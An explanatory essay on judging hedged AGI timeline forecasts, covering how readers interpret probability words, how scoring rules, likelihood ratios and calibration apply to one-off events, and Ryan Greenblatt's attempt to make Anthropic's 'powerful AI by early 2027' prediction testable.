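# Accountability for hedged and revised forecasts of early AGI

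## What a claim such as "a substantial chance by 2027" says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. The great majority of timelines are hedged, meaning they include a word or number that allows for AGI not arriving by the date given, as in "there is a substantial chance of AGI by 2027".

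If 2027 ends and no such system exists, people could still disagree about whether the forecast was wrong. The forecaster can reply that things with a substantial chance of happening often don't happen. A critic can reply that a forecast compatible with either outcome is uninformative. As of December 2026 no 2027 deadline has passed, so there is still time to work out what the claim means before the answer favours one side. Sceptics make similarly hedged claims, such as "AGI is unlikely this decade" and "language models may never get there", and these should be examined in the same way.

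### Event, date and probability

The claim combines an event (AGI), a date (by 2027) and a probability (a substantial chance). If any one of these is vague, the claim can't be refuted.

Definitions of AGI differ, and the milestones forecasters use on the way to it can be years apart. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode of August 2026, the host asked Lifland why superhuman AI arrives so soon in AI 2027, the scenario he and his colleagues published in April 2025. Lifland first asked what the host meant by superhuman, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about". A forecaster who never says which milestone he means can later claim success based on one that was reached, while his critic judges the forecast by another that was not.

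The date in such a claim is ambiguous, since "by 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Looser phrases are much more ambiguous. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the CIA's in-house journal in 1964, reports a survey that asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what such phrases meant in figures. For "next few years", 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five, so two readers of the same forecast could differ by two years on its deadline.

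"Substantial" does not specify a probability. Evidence of how people interpret the word is indirect, because Wark asked respondents about "substantial portion", which describes a quantity rather than a chance. Of those respondents, 36% rejected the phrase as unmeasurable, and the most frequent answer was 20–50%. If "substantial chance" covers a similarly wide range, a forecaster who thinks the probability is 20% and one who thinks it is 50% can both make the same claim.

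### A worked example

A well-considered timeline, when spelled out, is a probability distribution rather than a single date. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome, from particular arrival dates to "very late" and "never", and the probabilities add up to 100%. Here is an invented example, as a forecaster might have written it at the start of 2025.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
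|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 20% | 32% |
| 2028 | 13% | 45% |
| 2029 | 9% | 54% |
| 2030 | 7% | 61% |
| 2031 | 5% | 66% |
| 2032 | 4% | 70% |
| 2033 | 3% | 73% |
| 2034 | 3% | 76% |
| 2035 | 2% | 78% |
| 2036–2040 | 7% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | |

The right-hand column is the running total of the middle one. Two common summaries of such a table are the modal year and the median date, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the standard definitions of both. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, which in the table is 2027, at 20%. The median date is the time by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The running total is 45% at the end of 2028 and 54% at the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029, shortly after the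 middle of the year if the chance is even across the months.

The two summaries differ because the distribution is skewed to the right. AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast but could arrive long after it, so the probability rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. In this example, 12% of the probability lies before 2027 and 68% lies after it.

It follows that "2027 is the most likely year for AGI" and "AGI will probably not arrive by 2027" both accurately describe the same belief, so a forecaster who switches from one to the other has not retreated. She can also quote 12%, 20% or 32% for 2027 without changing her mind, depending on whether she means before the year starts, during it, or by its end. If she says "in the next few years" instead, the three readings that Wark's respondents favoured give 32%, 45% and 54% when each is taken to its latest date. Under the last reading,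 AGI is more likely than not, although the probabilities in the table have not changed.

Readers seem to have particular trouble with "most likely". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, showed 84 people two skewed bar charts, one of how long laptop batteries had lasted and one of how much jeans had shrunk in the wash. Participants completed a sentence of the form "It is … that the battery will last … hours", choosing both the word and the value. They most often chose the words "likely" and "most likely", and most participants (70% for the batteries, 63% for the jeans) chose the most common value, which accounted for only 27% of the batteries and 25% of the jeans. They then estimated the chance of the outcome they had picked, on average, at 63% for the batteries and 59% for the jeans.

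They made this error with the chart available to them. In a further experiment with 225 people, those who picked only the modal interval were very accurate when asked how many items on the chart fell inside it, but gave far too high a figure when asked for its probability. So people read the bars correctly and go wrong when they turn a "most likely" value into a probability. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, report the same pattern in six studies with 2,228 participants. Forecasting AGI is very different from judging batteries and jeans, and people may treat calendar years differently. But if they make the same mistake with years, a forecaster who calls 2027 the most likely year, and means 20%, should expect many readers to think it more likely than not.

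### How readers turn words into numbers

Intelligence agencies ran into this difficulty long before AI forecasters did. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds he and his colleagues had meant. Kent said he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed when they agreed to the wording.

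Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five grades of likelihood to numbers. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. Other colleagues objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and Kent eventually dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey suggests that Kent was right about some words and too hopeful about others. Wark defined consensus as at least 70% of respondents answering within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" met that threshold, with 90% of analysts close to 75%. "Could", "might" and "possibly" did not, and neither did "serious possibility", for which the analysts' answers clustered around two different values.

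More recent data show a similar spread. In 2026 the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski published, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the results of an online quiz in which over 5,000 people put a percentage on each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. "Likely" had a median of 75%, and the middle four-fifths of respondents fell between 60% and 85%. For "could happen" the median was 40% and the range 15–60%. "Realistic possibility" had an even wider range, 25–80%, and a median of 60%, although British intelligence officially defines it as 40–50%. Respondents saw the phrases without any context. They were volunteers, mostly well-educated native speakers of English, and a more mixed public would hardly agree more closely.

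An official definition of a probability word helps most when it appears beside the word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 924 people to read one of four versions of the same eight statements from American intelligence reports. One version gave the words alone, and another added the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The other two put the range behind a link or in a box that appeared under the mouse. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writer meant, and the researchers measured how far that range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% with words alone and about 40% with the link or the pop-up box. Fewer than half of the participants in those two groups looked at the official range, but even among those who did, the overlap reached only 44% with the link and 49% with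 the box. Numbers in brackets raised it to 66%, halving the mismatch found with words alone.

Wintle and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about negative words than about positive ones. Best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". This matters for sceptics, whose claims about AGI are usually negative. Kent had noticed a related problem. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet analysts using his chart had to call it improbable, and readers would take that as far more dismissive than the analysts intended. The forecaster in the table gives AGI a 32% chance by the end of 2027. An advocate of urgency would call that a substantial chance and a sceptic would call it unlikely, so they could disagree about the wording even though they accept the same number.

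### A number, a word or a bare "could"

Hedged forecasts differ in how much they reveal about the forecaster's view. One with a number and a date, such as "a 32% chance by the end of 2027", reveals the most. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that alone doesn't refute the forecast, but it can be recorded and scored alongside the same forecaster's other forecasts and those of a rival who said 5% or 70%.

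A phrase such as "a substantial chance" rules out some probabilities, since a forecaster who believed the chance was 1% could not honestly have written it. But nobody specified exactly which probabilities it rules out, and after the event the forecaster has an incentive to choose the most convenient cutoff. Kent, himself an intelligence analyst, wrote that analysts use phrases like "serious possibility" because they seem to carry a definite meaning while absolving the writer of responsibility for it.

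The claim "AGI could arrive by 2027" is almost untestable because it means only that the probability is above zero. It is consistent with arrival in 2027 or in 2060. "Could" is sometimes even weaker, since it may mean only that someone is capable of something. Kent's example was that the Soviets "could develop" a certain radar, with no evidence that they were doing so.

Such sentences are honest when a forecaster has no idea of the odds, and they are better than an invented percentage. Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible", without "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, for important events on which the evidence supported no odds, so that readers would make contingency plans. But many readers take a "could" sentence to mean something close to even odds, although it commits the writer to almost nothing. Half of the people in Kucharski's quiz put "could happen" at 40% or more. *Can > Will*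 (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) reports experiments in which people who saw that laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours wrote that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, although few did, while people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the same participants acted as both speakers and listeners. They called a sea-level rise of 45 cm "possible" when a chart gave it a frequency of 10%, and afterwards put its chance at 50%.

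### What a forecaster may answer for

People who ask whether a forecaster was wrong may mean any of three complaints, and they often shift between them within one argument.

They may be asking whether the event happened by the date and what probability the forecaster had given it. The forecaster in the table thought 2027 was about twice as likely to pass without AGI as with it, so that outcome can hardly count heavily against her. It would count more against someone who had given AGI a 90% chance. Judging forecasters this way requires a stated event, a date and a probability, given as a number or at least as a word whose range the author defined beforehand.

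They may be asking whether the evidence available at the time supported the number. Anyone can examine that before the deadline. In July 2025, when every date in the forecast was still in the future, Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to his team's model. The outcome does not settle whether the reasoning was sound, since a forecaster may reach the right year through a bad argument. Similarly, a sceptic who dismissed AGI by 2027 without giving a reason will have earned little credit for judgement if the year passes without it.

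Another question is what the forecaster led the audience to believe. The literal wording is only part of the evidence, because a title, a vivid story or a date repeated in every interview can suggest more confidence than the published probabilities support. Forecasters can't answer for every careless reader or headline writer, but it seems fair to hold them responsible for misreadings they could have foreseen. The experiments on "likely", "possible" and "can" make several of these easy to foresee. If a forecaster had a figure and could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding it in brackets, the forecaster chose to leave it out.

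A forecaster can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A forecaster who gave 32%, argued for it well and put "2027" on the cover may hold up against both the outcome and a review of the argument, and still have misled many people. No outcome can count against the claim "AGI could arrive by 2027", but the forecaster who made it still owes readers the reasons for raising the possibility and an explanation of why so many of them came away with a probability that the forecaster never stated.

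## What outcomes can show about a probability

A forecaster who gives AGI a 32% chance by the end of 2027 has allowed for both outcomes, so it isn't obvious how either could count against her. Philosophers of science encountered a more general form of this problem long before anyone forecast AGI.

### Popper's difficulty with probabilities

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in the 1930s, that a scientific statement is one that observation could refute. His standard example was "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can prove but one swan of another colour disproves.

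Probabilities don't fit this scheme. If someone says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, both heads and tails are compatible with the claim. Even a hundred heads in a row would be compatible with it, though wildly improbable. An outcome can strictly refute a probability claim only if the claim gave that outcome a probability of zero. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) quotes a passage in which Popper conceded that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification" and said that his theory would have to prove its worth on them.

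His remedy was for scientists to agree to treat a sufficiently improbable outcome as if the theory had ruled it out. This rule is a convention and doesn't follow from the mathematics of probability. The French mathematician Cournot had suggested much the same in 1843, and ordinary significance tests work this way. Before seeing the result, the tester picks a threshold, often 5%, and a group of outcomes whose total probability under the claim is below it. The tester rejects the claim if the result falls in that group. The group has to be chosen in advance because any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. If every improbable result counted as a refutation, the claim that the coin is fair would be rejected whatever the result.

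With a 5% threshold, the passing of a deadline without AGI refutes only forecasts that gave AGI more than a 95% chance of arriving by then. If AGI does arrive by the deadline, that refutes only forecasts that gave it less than a 5% chance. Neither outcome refutes the forecasts in between, which include those of nearly everyone who hedges. Popper's rule also works better for laboratory experiments than for AGI timelines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered probabilities objective properties of experimental setups. A physicist who gets a surprising result can usually run the experiment again, but nobody can rerun 2027 to test a forecast.

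### What one outcome can do

An outcome can favour one of two forecasters without refuting either. Suppose A gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and B gave it 6%. (These figures come from the debate over a forecast by the AI company Anthropic, which the next section describes.) The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the other gave it.

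A gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and B gave it 6%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the outcome favours B by a ratio of 0.94 to 0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. If it does arrive, the outcome favours A by a ratio of 0.50 to 0.06, or about 8 to 1.

Readers can update their prior odds by multiplying them by these ratios. A reader who initially thought A and B equally likely to have the right figure should give B about a 65% chance of having it if AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline, and A an 89% chance if it does. A reader who had good reasons to trust A three times as much as B should still favor A after a missed deadline, but only by 1.6 to 1.

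The evidence is lopsided because B took the greater risk. Non-arrival would be unsurprising on either forecast, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other, and a sceptic who treats it as vindication is claiming too much. It is even weaker evidence for one sceptic over another. If a third forecaster had said 1%, non-arrival would favour that forecaster over B by only 1.05 to 1, while arrival would favour B by 6 to 1.

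Small ratios compound when the forecasts recur. Suppose that at the start of each year without AGI, A gives the coming year 50% and B gives it 6%. After four such years, the ratios multiply to about 12 to 1 in B's favour. If AGI arrived in the third year instead, A would come out ahead by about 2.4 to 1, despite having been early twice. The ratios can be multiplied even though the years are connected, because each forecast already takes the earlier years into account. So a forecaster who postpones an even-odds date by a year every year accumulates evidence against his forecasts, although no single year refutes them.

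A likelihood ratio shows which of two forecasters came closer on a given outcome, but it doesn't measure how far either was from the truth, so both may be far off.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule gives each forecaster a score on each question, and these scores can be averaged over many questions. The two most common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and in both, lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

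Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. She expects to score (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

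Her report doesn't affect the last term, *q*(1 − *q*). The term (*p* − *q*)² is never negative and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting honestly.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a judge penalized forecasters by the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believed 30% and reported *p* would expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is lowest when *p* is zero, so the rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating.

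Here are the scores for A and B.

| | A (50%) | B (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if AGI does not arrive | 0.25 | 0.0036 |
| Brier score if AGI arrives | 0.25 | 0.8836 |
| Logarithmic score if AGI does not arrive | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Logarithmic score if AGI arrives | 0.69 | 2.81 |

A said 50%, so A gets the same score whatever happens. B scores very well or very badly, depending on the outcome. The gap between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the logarithmic score carries the same information as the earlier comparison. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. If a sceptic says an event will "never" happen, giving it a probability of 0, and it does happen, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the logarithmic score is infinite, and no later success can make the sceptic's average finite again.

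A score on a single question deserves little weight. If AGI doesn't arrive by the date, whoever gave it a probability of zero gets the best score, however poor their reasons. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but not necessarily on any one question.

### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Optimists and pessimists can both be badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% of them came true.

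Good calibration is compatible with knowing very little. Suppose dry and wet days alternate without exception, and three people forecast rain.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given for dry days | Chance of rain given for wet days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the forecast to decide when to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, since they should have been 100% and 0%, but anyone planning a picnic should still prefer them. Foster and Hart (2023) use this pair of forecasts to show that the Brier score has two parts. One is the calibration error, and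 the other measures how much the outcomes vary among the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same number. The second part accounts for all of the constant forecast's Brier score of 0.25.

In AI forecasting, people can easily achieve good calibration by filling their record with easy questions or by repeating the historical average. A record should therefore include the questions and other people's scores on them.

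Calibration also has no meaning for a single forecast of an event that, like the arrival of AGI, can happen at most once. To assess whether a 32% forecast is calibrated, a judge has to pool it with other claims by the same forecaster, perhaps about benchmark results or company revenue, and assume that skill at those carries over to AGI.

### How many claims it takes

Pooling runs into a shortage of claims. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of a series of independent events, and a critic suspects that such events really happen 40% of the time. The critic wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting the 20% if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the truth is 40%. The usual formula for the number of events is

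*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 0.2)]² ≈ 28.6

which rounds up to 29. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. In practice the critic would reject the 20% if ten or more of the 29 events happened. The exact binomial probabilities show that this rule condemns a correct forecaster 4.9% of the time and catches the wrong one 79% of the time, a shade under the target. If the forecaster said 40% and the critic suspected 20%, which is nearer to the usual complaint about early AGI dates, the formula gives 33.

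Larger errors in someone's probabilities take fewer outcomes to detect. If someone gave each of five independent events a 50% chance and none of them happened, the probability of that result under those figures would be only about 3%, so Popper's rule with a 5% threshold would reject them.

Nobody has 29 independent claims about when AGI will arrive. "AGI by 2027", "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2029" are three claims about one event. Claims about different milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of research, depend on many of the same causes, so a chip shortage could make them all fail. If every pair among 29 claims has a correlation of 0.3, their average is as uncertain as the average of about three independent claims. A record of 29 hits or 29 misses may therefore reflect a single assumption that happened to be right or wrong.

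### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even unlimited data wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Economists and statisticians have studied whether a test can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who knows only how the test works, and many of their results are discouraging.

If an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when a forecaster has given rain less than a 50% chance, any forecaster who follows a fixed rule will be badly miscalibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing her number partly at random, so that the opponent knows how likely she is to say each number but not which one she will say.

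The proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, whose loss is her calibration error, and an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to reveal his strategy first, she could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted figure, and her calibration error would be tiny over a long enough run. The minimax theorem implies that, when both players may randomise, the order in which they commit makes no difference to what each can guarantee. She must therefore have a randomised strategy that keeps her error low against every sequence of weather, and she needs no knowledge of meteorology to follow it.

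A tester might also check calibration on subsets of the days. If pairs of wet days always alternate with pairs of dry days, a constant 50% forecast is calibrated overall and on odd and even days taken separately, but it fails on the days that follow two dry ones, which are all wet. Yet Foster and Vohra explain in their survey that an ignorant forecaster can pass a list of such checks, even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out.

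Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a finite number of observations, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. The simplest case is a test that must decide after one observation, such as whether AGI arrived by a given deadline. Because the test has to pass people who report the true probability, whatever it is, it can hardly fail anyone.

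Demanding refutable claims doesn't help either, as Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Falsifiability* (2011). In their example, a client pays an expert to describe the contents of an urn with balls of *n* colours, and requires him to name at least one colour as impossible. The expert pays a penalty if a ball of that colour is drawn. An expert who has never seen inside the urn can pick the "impossible" colour at random, and the chance that the draw refutes him is then only 1/*n*, whatever the urn contains.

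The same trick works with an endless string of zeros and ones. The expert picks ten random digits and predicts that the first ten outcomes will not match them, then does the same with eleven digits for the next eleven outcomes, twelve for the next twelve, and so on. His theory makes a refutable prediction about every block, yet the chance that any of these predictions ever fails is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + … = 1/512, or about 0.2%. An AGI forecaster could do something similar by predicting that no company will announce AGI on the second Tuesday of next March. He runs almost no risk of being wrong, even though the claim is refutable, so asking only whether a forecast is falsifiable is too weak a test.

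These theorems show that passing a test the forecaster knew beforehand isn't proof of knowledge. They don't show that any actual forecaster is a charlatan. The strategies can require enormous amounts of calculation. Fortnow and Vohra, whose work the survey describes, constructed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring numbers that mathematicians believe no efficient method can factor. Nobody who publishes AGI timelines seems to use such a strategy to choose them.

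They also depend on assumptions that a tester can change. According to *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), there are tests that an uninformed forecaster can't pass, but they require the tester to use predictions that are contingent on data not yet observed. For AGI, this would mean asking a forecaster now what probability she will give next year if progress stalls and what she will give if it speeds up, so that she commits to both answers before she knows which will be convenient.

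In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) have the expert name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An uninformed expert can't manipulate this test if the process is one that people can learn from data, as standard statistical models are. Colin Stewart showed that a tester who already has an opinion about which processes are likely can usually separate experts from charlatans if he accepts what he considers a small risk of failing a real expert. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that Popper's criterion can again expose worthless theories if an informed expert can gather more information. All of these remedies require the tester to know something about the subject or to ask for more than a list of past predictions.

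### Comparing rivals

Outcomes can show more when two forecasters are compared. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the process and no contingent predictions. The test uses the likelihood ratio, the same calculation as for A and B. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes an exception when the two make nearly the same forecasts, though choosing the wrong one then does little harm. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) adds that, under reasonable requirements, the likelihood ratio is essentially the only test of this sort.

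Comparing forecasters works because an ignorant forecaster can prepare for a known test, but not easily for an informed rival whose forecasts he hasn't seen. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which Foster and Vohra's survey also covers, relies on the same difficulty. The tester collects every occasion when A said 50% and B said 6%, and counts how often the event happened. If it happened half the time, B can't excuse his 6% forecasts by pointing to his good record on other occasions.

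Comparing forecasters can identify one who knows the truth only under two conditions, and AGI forecasters may meet neither. The first is that an ignorant forecaster must not know in advance how his rival will forecast. If he does, the rival's forecasts become part of a known test, and the discouraging theorems apply again. These forecasters publish their models and constantly read one another's work. The second condition is that at least one of the forecasters must know the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if none of them does, each can produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify the one who knows.

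A comparison can rank forecasters without showing that the best one is good. Scoring rules have the same limit. An average Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on fair coin tosses, but it is a poor score for predicting rain that falls exactly every other day. Judging whether 0.25 is good therefore requires knowing how predictable the events were, and nobody knows that for AI progress. Comparisons are still useful because people who must plan for AGI have to rely on some forecast, and a comparison helps them choose one.

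### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics think that governments shouldn't use such numbers at all. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest statement of this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

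Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept, and that a probability alone is not such a reason. In their view, none of the three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic works for extinction from AI. Counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, fails because there are none. Calculating from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, fails because no such theory of AI exists. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they consider a guess "dressed up" as a number. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median estimate among professional-grade forecasters was 0.38%.

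A forecaster who doesn't explain his number might still appeal to his track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could reveal skill at judging very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes about a hundred million questions before the better forecaster is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the same kind of calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand. That is still too many to be practical, so the objection stands. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates, which gives an unsure forecaster a motive to give a higher probability.

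The difficulty of testing forecasts of rare events mostly doesn't apply to AGI dates. Forecasts of 20%, 32% or 50% are not forecasts of rare events, and the outcomes of a few dozen independent questions can distinguish between them. The difficulty does apply when sceptics dispute whether the chance of AGI by some date is 1% or 0.01%. The complaint that nobody lives to see the forecast scored also has little force for 2027, though a sceptic who says "not before 2060" is largely protected from being held to account.

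The lack of similar cases is only partly a problem for AGI forecasts. AGI has never arrived before, but AI systems have reached many lesser milestones, and forecasters can test their methods on those. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of milestones are more achievable and more meaningful, and that success with earlier milestones is evidence about later ones. Forecasters of extinction have no comparable milestones. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe current technology, while people are worried about a future kind. Timeline forecasts have a milder version of this problem, since the last steps to AGI may not resemble the earlier ones.

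Narayanan and Kapoor object to AGI forecasts in particular because nobody agrees what AGI is. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. They agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, but they thought such a narrow definition made the answer nearly useless for policy. Their objection applies fully to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because people who can't agree whether the event has happened can't calculate a likelihood ratio or score.

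A week after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused it of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which allows people to assign probabilities to unique events. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely accept such probabilities in principle, and object that these particular estimates are poorly supported. A better Bayesian reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the odds. Doing nothing about a possible AGI in 2027 makes sense only if the chance is small or preparation is useless, and those beliefs need support too.

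A reader also objected beneath the essay that if the probabilities are too uncertain to justify restricting AI, the same uncertainty should undermine the essay's own claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a note that whoever wants to limit people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a defensible principle for deciding who must justify a policy, but it gives no reason to think the low estimates are more accurate than the high ones.

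Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). According to the forum's summary of her post, stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. This seems correct for forecasts of dates. Declining to give a number makes a sceptic's view harder to check without making it any better founded. But Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation still stands, because a track record on AI milestones will stay short and correlated for years. Until it grows, people will have to judge a number mostly by the reasons behind it.

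## Fixing the event, the deadline and the conditions

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the web post announcing them, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". To test this forecast, people would first have to agree on what Anthropic predicted, by when and how confidently, but the company's own documents differ on these points.

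### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic listed four properties of powerful AI. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use any digital interface available to a person at a computer. It could also reason through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections.

The submission itself, dated 6 March (Anthropic, 2025), has the same definition but different forecasts. In one passage, the company anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is weaker than "we expect" and covers all of 2027. On the first page, it told officials that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". That forecast has no hedge but allows until January 2029.

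If powerful AI arrived in October 2027, the web post would have missed by several months, but both statements in the submission would hold. If it still hadn't arrived in 2029, the submission's statement about the administration would be false, but "could emerge as soon as" would still be defensible. A company that publishes three forecasts in one month has a good chance of being able to quote a correct one later.

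### Greenblatt's test

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at the non-profit Redwood Research, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. He knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for giving one.

Greenblatt worked from a fuller description of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei added that a company could run millions of copies of the system, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt inferred that such a workforce could automate three kinds of work:

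- **AI research and development.** The AI could keep improving AI without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- **Other scientific research.** In most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the remote work of any one company or laboratory, though there might not be enough computing power to do this everywhere at once.
- **White-collar jobs.** It could do the vast majority of those that people can do remotely, with enough computing power for perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

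One possible objection to this reading is that an AI can be cleverer than a Nobel laureate without replacing a whole company, because companies benefit from having many different minds. Greenblatt rejected this objection because Anthropic also describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He invited corrections in case he had misread Anthropic.

Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year and then allowed two extra months. If AI obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work at the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as clearly false. If AI could automate AI research but not most office work, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor clearly fulfilled. He thought automated AI research was the minimum that Anthropic had predicted, and the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

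The probability was harder to determine. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Greenblatt took Anthropic's other phrases, such as "could" and "pretty well on track", to suggest something above 25%. He settled on 50% for the sake of argument and gave his own estimate as 6%. A missed deadline would favour Greenblatt's estimate by about 1.9 to 1 if Anthropic meant 50%, but only by 1.25 to 1 if it meant 25%.

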